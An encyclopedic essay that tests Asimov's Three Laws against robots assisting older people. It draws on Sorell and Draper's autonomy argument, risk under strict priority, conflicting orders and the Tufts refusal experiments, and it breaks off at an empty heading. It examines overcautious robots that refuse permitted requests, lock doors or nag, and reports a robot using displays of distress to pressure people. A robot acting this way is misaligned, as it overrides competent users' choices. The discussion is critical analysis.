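# Extending Asimov's laws of robotics for robots that assist older people

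## Asimov's three laws and the robots that assist older people

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) invented for the robots in his science fiction. In order of priority, they require a robot to keep human beings from harm, to obey them, and to preserve itself. Engineers and philosophers have often started from these laws when thinking about real machines. One such machine is the assistive robot, which supports a person's daily life with physical help, reminders, monitoring or company. It works in the person's home, close to her body and habits, and she is often frail. Philosophers, roboticists and older people have argued that the Three Laws would guide such a robot badly. They have proposed further rules on privacy, honesty, human contact and autonomy, meaning a person's ability to set her own goals and choose how to pursue them.

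### The laws and what they were for

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has an engineer count the laws off on his gloved fingers. In that wording, a robot

1. "may not injure a human being", and may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm";
2. "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless "such orders would conflict with the First Law";
3. "must protect its own existence", so long as this "does not conflict with the First or Second Laws".

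The exceptions rank the laws strictly, so no gain under a lower law can outweigh any loss under a higher one. Read literally, the laws forbid a robot to bruise one person even to carry out a thousand useful orders.

The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, is much more demanding than the first, because a robot can avoid hitting anyone but cannot rescue everyone at once. The clause was not in the original law. The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" (1941), and the sentence from it in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics* forbids injuring a human being, even on another human's order, but doesn't mention inaction. Asimov recalled that he added the clause because of a satirical poem by the Victorian writer Arthur Hugh Clough, in which a modern commandment forbids killing but excuses people from striving "officiously to keep alive".

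Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating all three laws in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's early stories, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*. Asimov later placed a Zeroth Law above the other three, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, let humanity come to harm. He hinted at it in a 1950 story, where vast immobile machines do small harms to individuals for the good of the species, and stated it outright in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). One of his robots later concedes that nobody could apply the law, because humanity is an abstraction, while an injury to a person is something one can judge. The Zeroth Law has little bearing on a robot that looks after one person in one flat, except as a warning that adding a higher law can permit harms that the existing ones forbade.

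Asimov had grown tired of a stock plot of 1920s science fiction, in which a robot destroys its inventor. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) quotes him as saying that his own robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He compared them with other artefacts that people make safer by design, such as knives with hilts and staircases with banisters. The laws were the robots' safeguards, but he also needed plots, and he said that the laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with conflicts.

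Much of the trouble in Asimov's stories comes from the word "harm". In one, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. In his first robot story, a mechanical nursemaid pulls a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. This is plainly right, but the First Law has no provision for preferring a small injury to a large one. Clarke concludes more generally that almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk to tolerate.

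Asimov also tried removing the inaction clause. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep rushing to save people from radiation that ruins the robots but is reasonably safe for humans. Their owners order a few robots without the clause, then discover that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to.

Asimov wrote these failures into his stories deliberately, so it would be a little unfair to hold them against him as if he had drafted a safety standard. But he saw the laws as more than a plot device, and late in life he called them the only way in which rational people could deal with robots. The laws have also influenced roboticists, which is reason enough to test them on real work. Clarke reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov's collection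 *I, Robot* (1950) as a teenager, and Clarke thinks the laws have affected practising roboticists "if only subconsciously".

### "Runaround"

In the story that first sets out all three laws, a robot is caught in a conflict that strict priority should have made impossible. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, are on Mercury to look into reopening a mining station. The photocell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and only selenium can repair the banks. Donovan sends Speedy, a new and very expensive robot, to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned, and its radio signal shows it running in a rough circle around the pool. The men ride out on two antique robots, built to move only with a human on their shoulders to reassure a nervous public. When they find Speedy, it staggers about, recites Gilbert and Sullivan, and runs off.

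Powell works out the cause. In Asimov's imaginary engineering each law acts on the robot's brain as a "potential", a push with a certain strength. An order normally pushes harder than self-protection, so a robot will walk into danger when somebody tells it to. In this case two things have changed the strengths:

- The manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model because the machine costs so much.
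- Donovan gave his order casually, with no hint that lives depended on it, so the push from the Second Law is weak.

Gas seeping from the ground near the pool corrodes iron, so the danger to Speedy grows as the robot gets closer. The order drives Speedy toward the pool until the danger outweighs the order and drives the robot back. The two balance at one distance from the pool, and the points at that distance form a circle.

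Donovan first tries to increase the danger by having the robots the men are riding throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy. The acid gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy retreats, but it returns to its circle when the gas drifts away. Powell realizes that this could never have worked, because changing the strength of either law only moves the point where they balance. He then turns to the First Law by walking out into the sunlight, too far to get back alive by himself, and calling for help. The antique robot he rode out on responds first. It starts toward him without a rider, despite its built-in restriction, and ignores his order to stay away. He is still backing away from it when Speedy, which has left its circle, takes hold of him and carries him to the shade. The men then send Speedy to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns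 in 42 minutes.

Speedy acts on weights that trade off against each other. Had it followed the wording of the laws, it would have gone in, because the Second Law outranks the Third. Only the First Law works in the story as its wording suggests ("Two and 3 can't stand against it," says Powell). The weights come from a company protecting its investment and from a man's tone of voice, neither of which the laws mention. The antique robot ignores Powell's orders once he is in danger, even though he knew the danger and chose it. The First Law saves his life, through Speedy, but its power to override his orders also gives rise to the objection that people have a right to take risks.

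### What assistive robots do

Real assistive robots can do far less than Asimov's fictional ones. In *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) sort them by function into robots for medical monitoring, help with daily living and rehabilitation, and company. For testing rules, it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into fetching and lifting, reminders, monitoring, and company, because each can go wrong differently.

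A robot that fetches or lifts can hurt somebody directly. Justin, a robot from the German space agency, has a wheeled base and two arms and can make coffee, wipe tables and sweep floors. Other machines steady people as they walk. Zhao and colleagues describe a motorised walking frame from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that senses the force of the user's hands and drives its wheels accordingly.

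A socially assistive robot helps mainly by talking, prompting and keeping company, so its risks come mostly from what it says, how often, and to whom. Giraff, a wheeled robot about a metre tall, gives reminders and has a video link through which a relative or nurse can call. It appears in at least four of the twenty research projects reviewed in *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023). Kompai, another wheeled robot in the review, was mainly for monitoring and could recognise faces, detect falls and record medical data. Khaksar and colleagues reserve the term "companion robot" for machines that perform no tasks and are meant to improve a person's life just by being there, though they note that some robots both perform tasks and provide company.

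The categories overlap in most robots. Care-O-bot 3, which a European project led from the University of Hertfordshire used between 2011 and 2014, could grasp objects, give reminders and monitor activity in the home. This overlap makes it hard to write separate rules for each job, because a camera that lets a robot find a cup can also record who drank from it and when.

Few of these machines have reached ordinary homes. In *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty*, Higgins, Potter and colleagues (2025) found few assistive robots in use and few deployable ones on the market, despite abundant research. They partly blame researchers who start with a particular robot and then look for a need. Single-purpose equipment may be more widely used. Zhao and colleagues describe the XFCS-A, a toileting machine for bedridden patients, as popular in hospitals and homes, but give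 no figures. Household robots that do several jobs for a person living alone are still mostly research machines, so arguments about their rules are mostly about future robots.

Higgins and colleagues ran seven workshops around the United Kingdom in 2022 with older people, carers and healthcare professionals, 61 participants in all, counting some who came more than once. Older people described a fear of falling that made them do less, which in turn made them more afraid. Some had trouble remembering to take medication at the right time. The professionals named preventing falls and managing medication among the jobs a robot might take on. The researchers also showed participants six imaginary robots. All the participants saw the value of "EasyUp", which would offer an arm on the stairs, but nobody wanted to use the toileting robot, though most thought it could help people in worse health. The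 sample was small and self-selecting, as the researchers say, so the findings support using falls and medication as test cases but can't be used to estimate what older people in general want.

### Rules, values and duties

People who propose new "laws" for robots that assist older people may mean any of three things, and an objection to one may not apply to the other two.

In one sense, a rule is an instruction that the robot follows, such as "Remind her about the tablet at eight; if she declines, ask once more after half an hour, then stop." Anyone can check whether the robot follows it by watching. The Three Laws are commandments, which are short rules addressed to the robot itself.

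Another is a value that the design serves. The reminder rule above serves autonomy because it lets her refuse. An off switch would too, though it is not a rule. Independence is a separate value, the ability to carry out one's choices without the permission, help or resources of others. A woman who decides for herself to go upstairs but needs a robot's arm to get there has autonomy but not much independence. Values can also conflict in a design, and a value alone does not determine what the robot should do when the tablet is still on the table at half past eight.

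The last is a duty on the maker, such as testing that a robot which restarts after a power cut does not prompt its user to take a second dose of medicine, or explaining to the buyer what the camera records. Only the company can breach a duty of this kind, and a court or regulator can hold it to account if it does. Some roboticists think the most important rules should all take this form.

Speedy's case involves a rule, a value and disclosure. The rule is the Second Law. The value is sparing an expensive machine, and the manufacturer strengthened the Third Law for that reason. It announced the change in its advance notices for the model, which met any duty to disclose it, but the two men still nearly died.

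### A case for testing the laws

In an invented case, a woman of 82 lives alone. She has capacity in the medical and legal sense, meaning she can understand, weigh and communicate the particular decision in front of her. She has fallen twice in the past year, takes a tablet twice a day and likes steep walks. The robot in her home fetches things, reminds her about the tablet, watches for falls and talks with her. Her daughter wants it to send reports.

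Suppose an older woman does not take her tablet one morning and gets ready for a hill walk. The First Law's inaction clause gives the robot a reason to interfere with both choices, but no way to tell whether she has accepted a harm or overlooked it. She tells the robot to keep the morning private, but her daughter has told it to pass on everything. Both are orders from human beings under the Second Law, which does not rank them. Some participants in Higgins and colleagues' workshops wanted the person the robot serves to have control. That favours the mother, but it leaves open what the robot should do if she falls on the hill and still wants nobody told. If she asks the robot to come along and carry her bag, it must obey even if the path could damage its wheels, because the Second Law takes priority over the Third.

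## The First Law and a person's right to take risks

Tom Sorell, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, argued in 2017 that the First Law is wrong for a robot that helps someone go on living her own life. He was writing in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. Sorell worked on the European project that adapted Care-O-bot 3 as a home companion.

### Sorell's argument

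The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An assistive robot exists to prolong the time in which an older adult can act on her own choices and lead her own life, as other competent adults do.
2. Leading one's own life includes taking some risks. Falling is an everyday hazard after 65, and a person can rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to a life under heavy monitoring.
3. The First Law forbids a robot to let her take such a risk.
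4. So a robot that follows the First Law defeats its own purpose.

The first premise doesn't hold for every robot. Sorell grants that Asimov's laws would suit a machine whose main goal was to keep an elderly person safe, so he needs a reason to prefer the other goal. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, find one in how people treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, and his family may dislike the company he keeps, but their disapproval doesn't normally settle what he should do. Treating an older woman differently would be justified only if being old made her less able to run her life. Stiff joints and forgetfulness aren't enough, because nobody takes decisions away from younger adults for those reasons. In a University of Warwick statement, *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics supplemented for 21st century care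 robots* (2014), Sorell adds that denying older people the choices of other adults gives them "an arbitrarily worse moral status".

This is a strong argument, partly because it doesn't depend on risk being good for anyone. But it commits Sorell to treating a woman of 82 much as he would treat a man of 50, which is hard to reconcile with some of his own exceptions.

The third premise holds only if the inaction clause covers the chance of harm as well as harm itself. The clause forbids letting a human "come to harm", and most walks harm nobody. CORDIS's *Why Asimov's Laws of Robotics should be updated for the 21st century*, a summary from the European Commission's research news service, says that a robot breaks the law through inaction if it lets its user make a decision that could end in a fall.

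Asimov's robots do read the First Law that way. In "Little Lost Robot", robots rush to save technicians from radiation even where a person could safely stay for half an hour, because he might forget the time and stay an hour. The technicians argue with the robots and then strictly order them to keep away, but neither works. "They couldn't take chances," a general explains. A robot that reasoned like this would stop a woman with two recent falls from walking on the hill, and probably from using her own stairs.

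### The steep walk

Sorell's example is a user who wants to take a steep walk. He thinks that both robots and relatives should respect such a decision, which means they should not stop her or tell others what she does. In the invented case of the 82-year-old, then, the robot may not lock the door or message the daughter that her mother has gone up the hill.

The robot can still mention that the path is icy or that the morning tablet is still on the table, since she may have overlooked either. Sorell and Draper favour sensors that alert the user over those that alert an outsider. They also suggest that she should be able to switch off prompts, such as reminders to use a walking frame, and switch them back on later. Without that option, the prompts would pressure her more than inform her.

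Deciding what to tell the daughter is harder if the mother falls. Sorell and Draper think that privacy supports autonomy, because people discover their limits by trying things unobserved, so a robot shouldn't normally report on its user without permission. They also think a competent person may decide for herself whether a fall is an emergency. But they accept that a robot should sometimes report a fall against her wishes, and they don't give a rule for when. One workable rule would be for the robot to ask her whether to call someone, accept a clear "no", and call for help if she is confused or doesn't answer. Rescuers would then need to know where she is, but the daughter still wouldn't need a log of every walk.

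Sorell limits his claim in *The Conversation* to cases where "only minor injury results" from a competent adult's decision. But the robot has to act before anybody knows what the injury will be. A fall on a steep path may leave a bruise or a broken hip, so his condition doesn't clearly cover his own example. Sorell and Draper go further in their 2014 paper, allowing that autonomy might take priority even where the harm is not so minor, provided that it is tolerable and survivable. They note that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90. They still want a high threshold for interfering, since being overcautious could undermine the older person's autonomy entirely.

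Under either version, somebody must judge how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. If the First Law has strict priority, they cannot weigh that risk against how much the walk matters to her.

### What strict priority does with small risks

Suppose the woman asks the robot to bring down a box of photographs from the top of a wardrobe. If the robot obeys, the box might slip. If it refuses, she might climb on a chair and get the box herself. In this invented example, the chance of an injury is 0.0010 if the robot obeys and 0.0009 if it refuses.

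Asimov's wording doesn't mention probabilities, so applying it takes some interpretation. A natural reading is that a robot that can't see the future should choose the action with the lower chance of injury, and consider orders only when the chances are equal. On that reading, the robot must refuse whether she is mildly curious about the photographs or needs them for her husband's funeral.

The two risks differ by 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. If the robot refused 10,000 such orders, it would prevent one injury on average, and at ten orders a day that would take nearly three years. A rule that allowed weighing would compare the badness of the injury, *H*, with the value to her of getting what she asked for, *V*, on the same scale. The robot should then obey whenever

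*V* > 0.0001 × *H*.

If the injury counts as 1,000, the order only needs to be worth slightly more than 0.1. Strict priority removes *V* from the calculation.

It also makes the Second Law almost irrelevant. Two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so a robot with perfect measurements would almost never need an order to break a tie. A real robot would have only rough estimates. *Principles of Robotics* (2016), a set of principles from a retreat organised by British research councils, raises the question of how a robot could know all the ways in which a human might come to harm. If it can't, the difference between estimates of 0.0010 and 0.0009 is mostly noise, and the robot would be refusing her because of an error in its estimate.

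Philosophers call strict priority "lexical priority", and the trouble it has with risk goes well beyond robots. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways in which a theory of this kind could treat a chance of breaking its top rule:

- It could count any chance above zero. The theory then forbids nearly everything, because nearly every action has some chance of breaking the rule. A robot under the inaction clause would be worse off still, since doing nothing also carries some risk.
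- It could count only certainties, in which case the top rule would almost never apply.
- It could set a threshold and ignore smaller chances. Two actions might then each be acceptable, whether or not the other happens, and yet be unacceptable together.

To illustrate the last problem, suppose the threshold is 0.0010 and two errands each carry a 0.0008 chance of injury, again an invented figure. The robot may do either errand alone, but not both, because if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leads to an injury is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)², or about 0.0016. A day's help could easily include dozens of errands.

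*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories which rank considerations strictly can still give satisfactory guidance under risk. It also gives a good reason for wanting such a ranking, which is that nobody should lose their life for the trivial pleasures of others, however many people would benefit. But that reason concerns trade-offs between people. When the woman asks for her photographs, most of the risk and all of the benefit are hers, so the ranking protects her mainly from her own preferences. Even a coherent threshold has to be set at some level, and whoever sets it decides how much risk she may take in her own home. If Sorell is right about older adults, she should normally set it herself.

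### What counts as harm

The calculation counted only physical injury as harm. The First Law uses "injure" in its first half but "harm" in its second, and harm can cover much more.

In the podcast episode *The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021), the philosopher of robotics Sean Welsh counts both a blow and an insult as harm but thinks a blow is far more severe. The distress an insult causes matters in a home, where a robot might scold or nag all day. But distress is hard to use as a guide to action, because sparing someone's feelings now can hurt her more later. Asimov's mind-reading robot made this mistake. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers points out in Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016) that it failed to foresee the greater harm when the truth came out.

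Other harms build up slowly. Welsh says that one greasy takeaway does little damage, while one every night for ten or twenty years might give a person a heart condition. The robot can't single out one takeaway as the harmful one, and if it nags about every one, its owner may reasonably feel bossed around.

A robot's help can also cause its user to lose skills. Each drink it fetches spares her a trip to the kitchen and a small chance of falling, but after a year she may be weaker and less steady. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) includes a scenario in which a woman should walk to help her leg ulcers heal but stays in her chair because she is afraid of falling. Preventing a fall today may make one more likely next year, and the First Law's inaction clause sets no time limit, so a robot can't use it to decide which fall to prevent.

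Loss of liberty is also a harm. A robot that doesn't count it as one can justify confining people to prevent the other harms. Bartneck mentions the film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer imposes a curfew to protect people from themselves. A robot in an older person's home could similarly lock the front door.

A defender of the First Law could reply that losing one's liberty is also a harm, so the law, read correctly, already forbids locking the door. This is fair, because a woman shut in her flat is plainly worse off. But the robot then has two conflicting duties under the same law, because it harms her by stopping her and may allow her to come to harm by letting her go. The order of the Three Laws can't settle this conflict, since both duties come from the First Law.

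Comparing the chances of harm doesn't help either. Stopping her is certain to take away some of her liberty, whereas injury from the walk is only possible. If the robot minimises the chance of any harm, it must let her go. It must also let her face far worse dangers, so long as injury isn't certain, although the same law had required it to keep her off the stairs.

If the First Law's ban on harming a person took priority over its ban on letting a person come to harm, a robot couldn't pull an older woman out of the path of a car when doing so would bruise her arm.

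To give sensible answers, the robot has to know how bad missing a walk is compared with breaking a wrist for this particular woman. Once it weighs harms this way, the law becomes something like "do what is best for her, all things considered". That is a reasonable instruction for a good nurse, but it is no longer a strict ranking, and following it depends almost entirely on judgement.

### Lifting and rehabilitation

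Some useful help unavoidably involves pain or risk. Sorell and Draper mention Riba, a robot from the Japanese research institute Riken that can carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair. Riba might pinch, bruise or drop an older woman while lifting her, but leaving her in bed would also harm her. A human carer would ask whether she wants to get up and, if she does, lift her carefully. The First Law requires the robot to avoid both harms, whatever her answer.

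Rehabilitation almost always involves some discomfort. After a stroke, a patient may have to repeat unpleasant movements many times to recover the use of an arm. If the robot counts pain as harm, it must withhold these exercises even when she wants them, because the First Law makes no exception for pain a person accepts. If she refuses the exercises, she may lose the use of the arm, so the law's inaction clause gives the robot a reason to force her to do them.

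Sorell and Draper observe that physiotherapists coax patients and sometimes coerce them. They suggest that whether a robot may do the same could depend on what the patient agreed to when it came into her home. Consent would then matter in a way it doesn't under the First Law, though her agreement doesn't obviously bind her months later, when her shoulder hurts. They also point out that taking away a robot with several functions would remove the other help it gives. A patient who knew this might do the exercises mainly to keep that help.

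They see less of a problem with a robot that declines to do what she could reasonably do for herself. She loses some convenience but may stay stronger, and the robot doesn't move her body against her will.

### Capacity

So far the woman has had capacity. Sorell and Draper write about users with only moderate physical disability and nearly complete cognitive functioning, and the Warwick statement gives priority to autonomy except when a person lacks capacity.

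They test that priority with an extreme case from earlier writers on robot ethics, in which a user tells a lifting robot to drop her from a high balcony. They think the robot should refuse even if the request is competent, because it normally couldn't tell a competent request from one caused by, say, treatable depression.

The robot's inability to verify that a decision is competent can't be its only reason to refuse the drop from the balcony. It can't verify that the steep walk is a competent decision either, so it would have to refuse both, and the user would be back under something like the First Law. The drop is also almost certainly fatal, and the robot itself would do the killing. On the walk, she may fall if the robot wrongly defers to her, but if it wrongly stops her, she loses something she values, perhaps every week. Doubts about capacity should therefore count for more as the possible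 harm gets worse, which is another judgement that strict priority leaves out.

Dementia that fluctuates is harder than either case. The woman might be able to explain the risks of the hill at ten in the morning but be unable to say by evening where the path leads. Capacity concerns a particular decision, and hers changes during the day, so a single setting chosen when the robot arrives would be wrong for part of most days. The robot might notice that she keeps asking the same question or goes out at three in the morning, but these are weak signs, since people who sleep badly also go out at night. If the robot is too quick to doubt her capacity, it will confine her, but waiting too long may let her wander off in the cold.

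Sorell's argument doesn't provide a method for dealing with this, and he didn't claim that it did. Someone who knows her would have to assess the decisions that matter and reassess them as she changes. While she still has capacity, she could also agree on which signs the robot should report and to whom.

The First Law is still not a good guide when she lacks the capacity to make a decision. A robot that holds her back at the door may terrify her. She may also enjoy a walk with company even if she can't judge whether the hill is safe, and someone would have to weigh that pleasure against the risk of a fall.

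### Serious injury, other people and rescue

Many people in their fifties climb mountains or ride motorcycles, and few would want a household robot to stop them. If older people deserve the same choices, a competent woman of 82 may risk serious injury too, and Sorell's limit of minor injury looks too strict. Sorell and Draper partly answer this objection by arguing that death and sudden medical emergencies disrupt or destroy a person's ability to choose, so preventing them protects her autonomy. This explains why a robot should break off an activity if she collapses. It doesn't justify stopping her because of a small chance that she will collapse, since the same reasoning would justify stopping every mountaineer.

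The Warwick statement makes a further exception where living in one's own way is "highly likely to lead to the need for rescue". The exception has some justification, because rescues cost money and can put rescuers in danger. But young climbers need rescuing too, so if the exception is based on these effects on others, it should apply at every age. These effects are also a stronger reason to ask her to carry a phone and check the weather than to keep her in. And one steep walk on a dry day is far from "highly likely" to require a rescue.

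An older person can accept a risk to herself, but she can't accept direct danger on her neighbours' behalf. If she lets a bath overflow in an upstairs flat, the water may bring down the ceiling on the person below. Sorell and Draper would let the robot, or sensors in the home, cut off the water and then ask her what to do next, without handing the decision to an outsider. The First Law suits this case fairly well, because it protects every human being and doesn't allow one person's order to excuse harm to another.

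The effect on carers is harder to dismiss. If the woman breaks her hip, her daughter may have to give up work to look after her. Sorell and Draper discuss the objection that their approach treats carers as threats to autonomy and overlooks their hard work and sacrifice. On that view, the more a person depends on others, the less risk she should be free to take and the more the robot may report. Sorell and Draper aren't persuaded, and they put the burden of proof on the carers. But they also say that trade-offs with high dependence don't arise for users as able as theirs, so they leave the question unanswered. The Warwick statement, a few months later, lists high dependence as a possible exception.

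The daughter does have something at stake, which is a good reason for her mother to talk to her before deciding how the robot should respond to risks. But that isn't enough to give the daughter a veto, just as the middle-aged man whose daughter does his laundry doesn't need her permission to go for a walk.

### The case for a protective robot

Some people want protection more than they want to be left alone. A woman who has spent a night on the floor after a fall may buy a robot so that it will step in next time. If it held back to preserve her autonomy, it would go against her choice. Protection can also give her more freedom. Older people in the British workshops said that fear of falling made them do less. Someone who trusted a robot to steady her might go out more, though this would need to be tested in a trial. Participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups tended to put autonomy first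 but made exceptions for safety in certain cases.

Besides, people don't usually choose to fall. The woman accepts the risk of falling when she sets out, but a robot that catches her overrides no decision of hers. Salge (2017), in *Asimov's Laws won't stop robots harming humans*, notes that many factory robots shut down as soon as a person comes near, which would be useless in a care robot that might need to catch someone. A rule that only prohibited injuring people, and didn't cover inaction, would allow the robot to let someone fall.

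This suggests narrowing the inaction clause rather than deleting it. The robot would still prevent harm that its user has not accepted, but when a competent user has accepted a risk to herself, it would warn her once, help her prepare, and stay ready to catch her. Under this rule, Asimov's technicians could work without interference and the willing stroke patient could do her exercises.

If the First Law is narrowed to allow risks that an older person has accepted, the robot still has to determine which risks those are. She may have agreed to walk up a hill without noticing the ice, or missed a tablet because she forgot it. Often the robot can find out only by asking her and acting on the answer. This gives a good deal of power to whoever answers, which may be her daughter if she is also in the house.

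## The Second and Third Laws: orders, refusals and self-protection

The Second Law doesn't rank a mother's orders against her daughter's, and other people may give a robot orders too. In the home of the invented 82-year-old, these people include a visiting nurse, a doctor, a neighbour, and a technician from the company that services the robot. The lack of a ranking hardly matters in "Runaround", because the two engineers want the same thing, but families and carers often want different things. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) discusses the tensions that a care robot can create between older people, their professional carers, and the relatives or friends who also look after them.

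### One tablet and two orders

Suppose that on Monday the woman tells the robot, "Do not remind me about the tablet." On Tuesday the nurse finds too many tablets left in the box and tells the robot, "Remind her." At eight on Wednesday morning the robot has to disobey one of them.

The robot could follow the latest order, but then the woman and the nurse could keep reversing each other. If it followed the earliest, a daughter who set up the robot before delivery could permanently override her mother's orders. Or it could apply the First Law, whose inaction clause requires the reminder because a missed tablet carries some risk. But then the robot would have reminded her even if the nurse had said nothing, so the woman's order would have no effect.

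It is better to ask what the nurse and the woman are each entitled to decide. The nurse knows more about the tablet, including what may happen if the woman skips it. But the woman is entitled to decide whether a machine speaks to her in her own kitchen at eight in the morning, as long as she has the capacity to make that decision. If the nurse telephoned every morning instead, the woman could choose not to answer. So the robot should stay quiet on Wednesday.

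The nurse may have a reason that the woman hasn't heard. The robot can tell the woman, once, that the nurse wants the reminders turned back on, and ask whether she agrees. It should also tell the nurse straight away that it can't take this order from her. Otherwise the nurse would leave believing that the reminders were on, which could be dangerous. This reveals to the nurse that the woman has turned them off, but the nurse has already counted the tablets.

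The robot also has to find out what the woman meant. "Do not remind me" might cover one morning when she has a visitor, or every morning from now on. The robot could have cleared this up on Monday with one question. Whether it should obey her also depends on whether she can still understand what skipping the tablet does, and whether skipping it endangers other people, as it might with an infectious disease.

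Some people would settle such disputes by asking who owns the robot. *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports a public poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, which drew 325 responses and presented two cases. Emma, who is 68 and an alcoholic, is too unwell to fetch things herself and orders a drink against her doctor's advice. Jack, who is 42, severely obese and recovering from a stroke, orders junk food. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else did. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

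Ownership justifies some limits, so a hospital that lends out a robot needn't let it fetch whisky. But a landlord who owns the kitchen doesn't decide what the tenant eats. Emma also can't get the drink herself, so a robot that refuses her controls her more than a disapproving relative controls a drinker who can walk to the shop.

One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together. For the woman and her nurse, that would probably work better than any rule that ranks their orders, as long as the woman could change her mind later.

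### Grounds for refusing

The Second Law lets a robot refuse an order only when obeying would conflict with the First. A human helper has other reasons to refuse, and a robot in a home needs at least these four:

| Ground | Invented example | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The woman asks the robot to carry hot oil past a visiting toddler | Somebody moves the toddler |
| Lack of authority | A neighbour tells it to cancel the nurse's visit | The woman gives the order herself |
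| Another person's property or privacy | The woman asks it to open a letter addressed to her daughter | The daughter agrees |
| Inability | The woman asks for a box that is too heavy for its arm | Somebody empties the box |

When a robot refuses an older woman's order, it should tell her why, because the reason determines what she can do next. She can choose to accept a risk to herself, but she needs her daughter's permission if the order would invade her daughter's privacy. If the robot explains every refusal with "I can't", she may call a technician when she only needed to ask her daughter.

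Under the Three Laws, property and privacy count only if their loss is a kind of harm. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues imagine a robot that tears a plank off the neighbour's fence when a contractor asks for one more floor plank. Nobody is hurt, so a robot following the Second Law literally might well do this. By contrast, in a competition entry described in Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition*, a home robot gives a mother's work materials only to her.

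A person's authority to give a robot an order can also depend on when they give it. In another example from Briggs and colleagues, a care-home resident asks a robot to help in her room when its job is to stay in the common area. She is generally entitled to its help, but she doesn't have the authority to take it away from the other residents at that moment.

### Rejecting commands at Tufts

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, programmed a small humanoid robot at Tufts University to refuse some commands and explain why. They list five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it:

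1. The robot knows how to do it.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Its social role obliges it to do what this person asks.
5. Doing it would break no ethical or other norm.

They write the last two as a rule of logic:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and doesn't have permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from people's roles. A supervisor's wishes create an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator may set. The robot has permission to leave a goal undone if the goal is unsafe, meaning that it could harm an agent, including the robot itself.

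In the demonstration, the robot stands on a raised surface and sits and stands on command. A person then tells it to walk forward. It starts its walking routine, but its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses and explains why. When the person repeats the command, the robot has already stored the fact that there is no support ahead, and it immediately rejects the goal as unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot treats the promise as an exception to its safety rule and walks when it is next told to. In other demonstrations, it refuses to walk into an obstacle and refuses a command from a person without the right role.

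These rules can represent the woman and her nurse, but they don't settle the dispute. If both are supervisors, the robot has an obligation to give the reminders and an obligation not to, and Briggs and Scheutz give no rule for choosing between supervisors. Letting only an administrator control the reminders would settle it, but someone would first have to decide who the administrator is. The rules still improve on the Second Law because a programmer has to write down each person's role, and the woman can then ask why her daughter has hers.

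The promise to catch the robot is more worrying, because the robot does not check whether the person means it or is standing close enough. A neighbour in the woman's home might just as easily assure the robot that the doctor has approved a second tablet. The robot should ask for better evidence when the possible harm is worse.

Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations proofs of concept. They hand-coded the procedure for choosing explanations and left systematic testing for later. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) continues the work with robots that check whether the speaker has authority and give reasons for refusing.

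A refusal can also change what people do. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which people told a robot to knock down towers of drinks cans, including a red tower that it had apparently just built. The robot protested about the red one, showed signs of distress if the person persisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who still had other towers to knock down turned to those when the robot protested. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which did no moral reasoning.

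This is encouraging if the robot is refusing to hurt somebody, but less welcome if it pleads with the woman when she turns off her reminders. People gave way to a robot over a pile of cans, so one that sounds distressed might well pressure her into reversing a decision she is entitled to make.

The wording of a refusal also matters. In another experiment that Briggs and colleagues summarise, 58 American adults watched videos of a robot refusing to give a hint in a board game or to look for money in an absent player's wallet. The robot refused with either a mild question or a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh a response to the hint request, and only that combination clearly made the robot less likeable. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too soft a response to the wallet request. The oldest viewer was 61, so people in their eighties might react differently.

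### Disobedience in a care home

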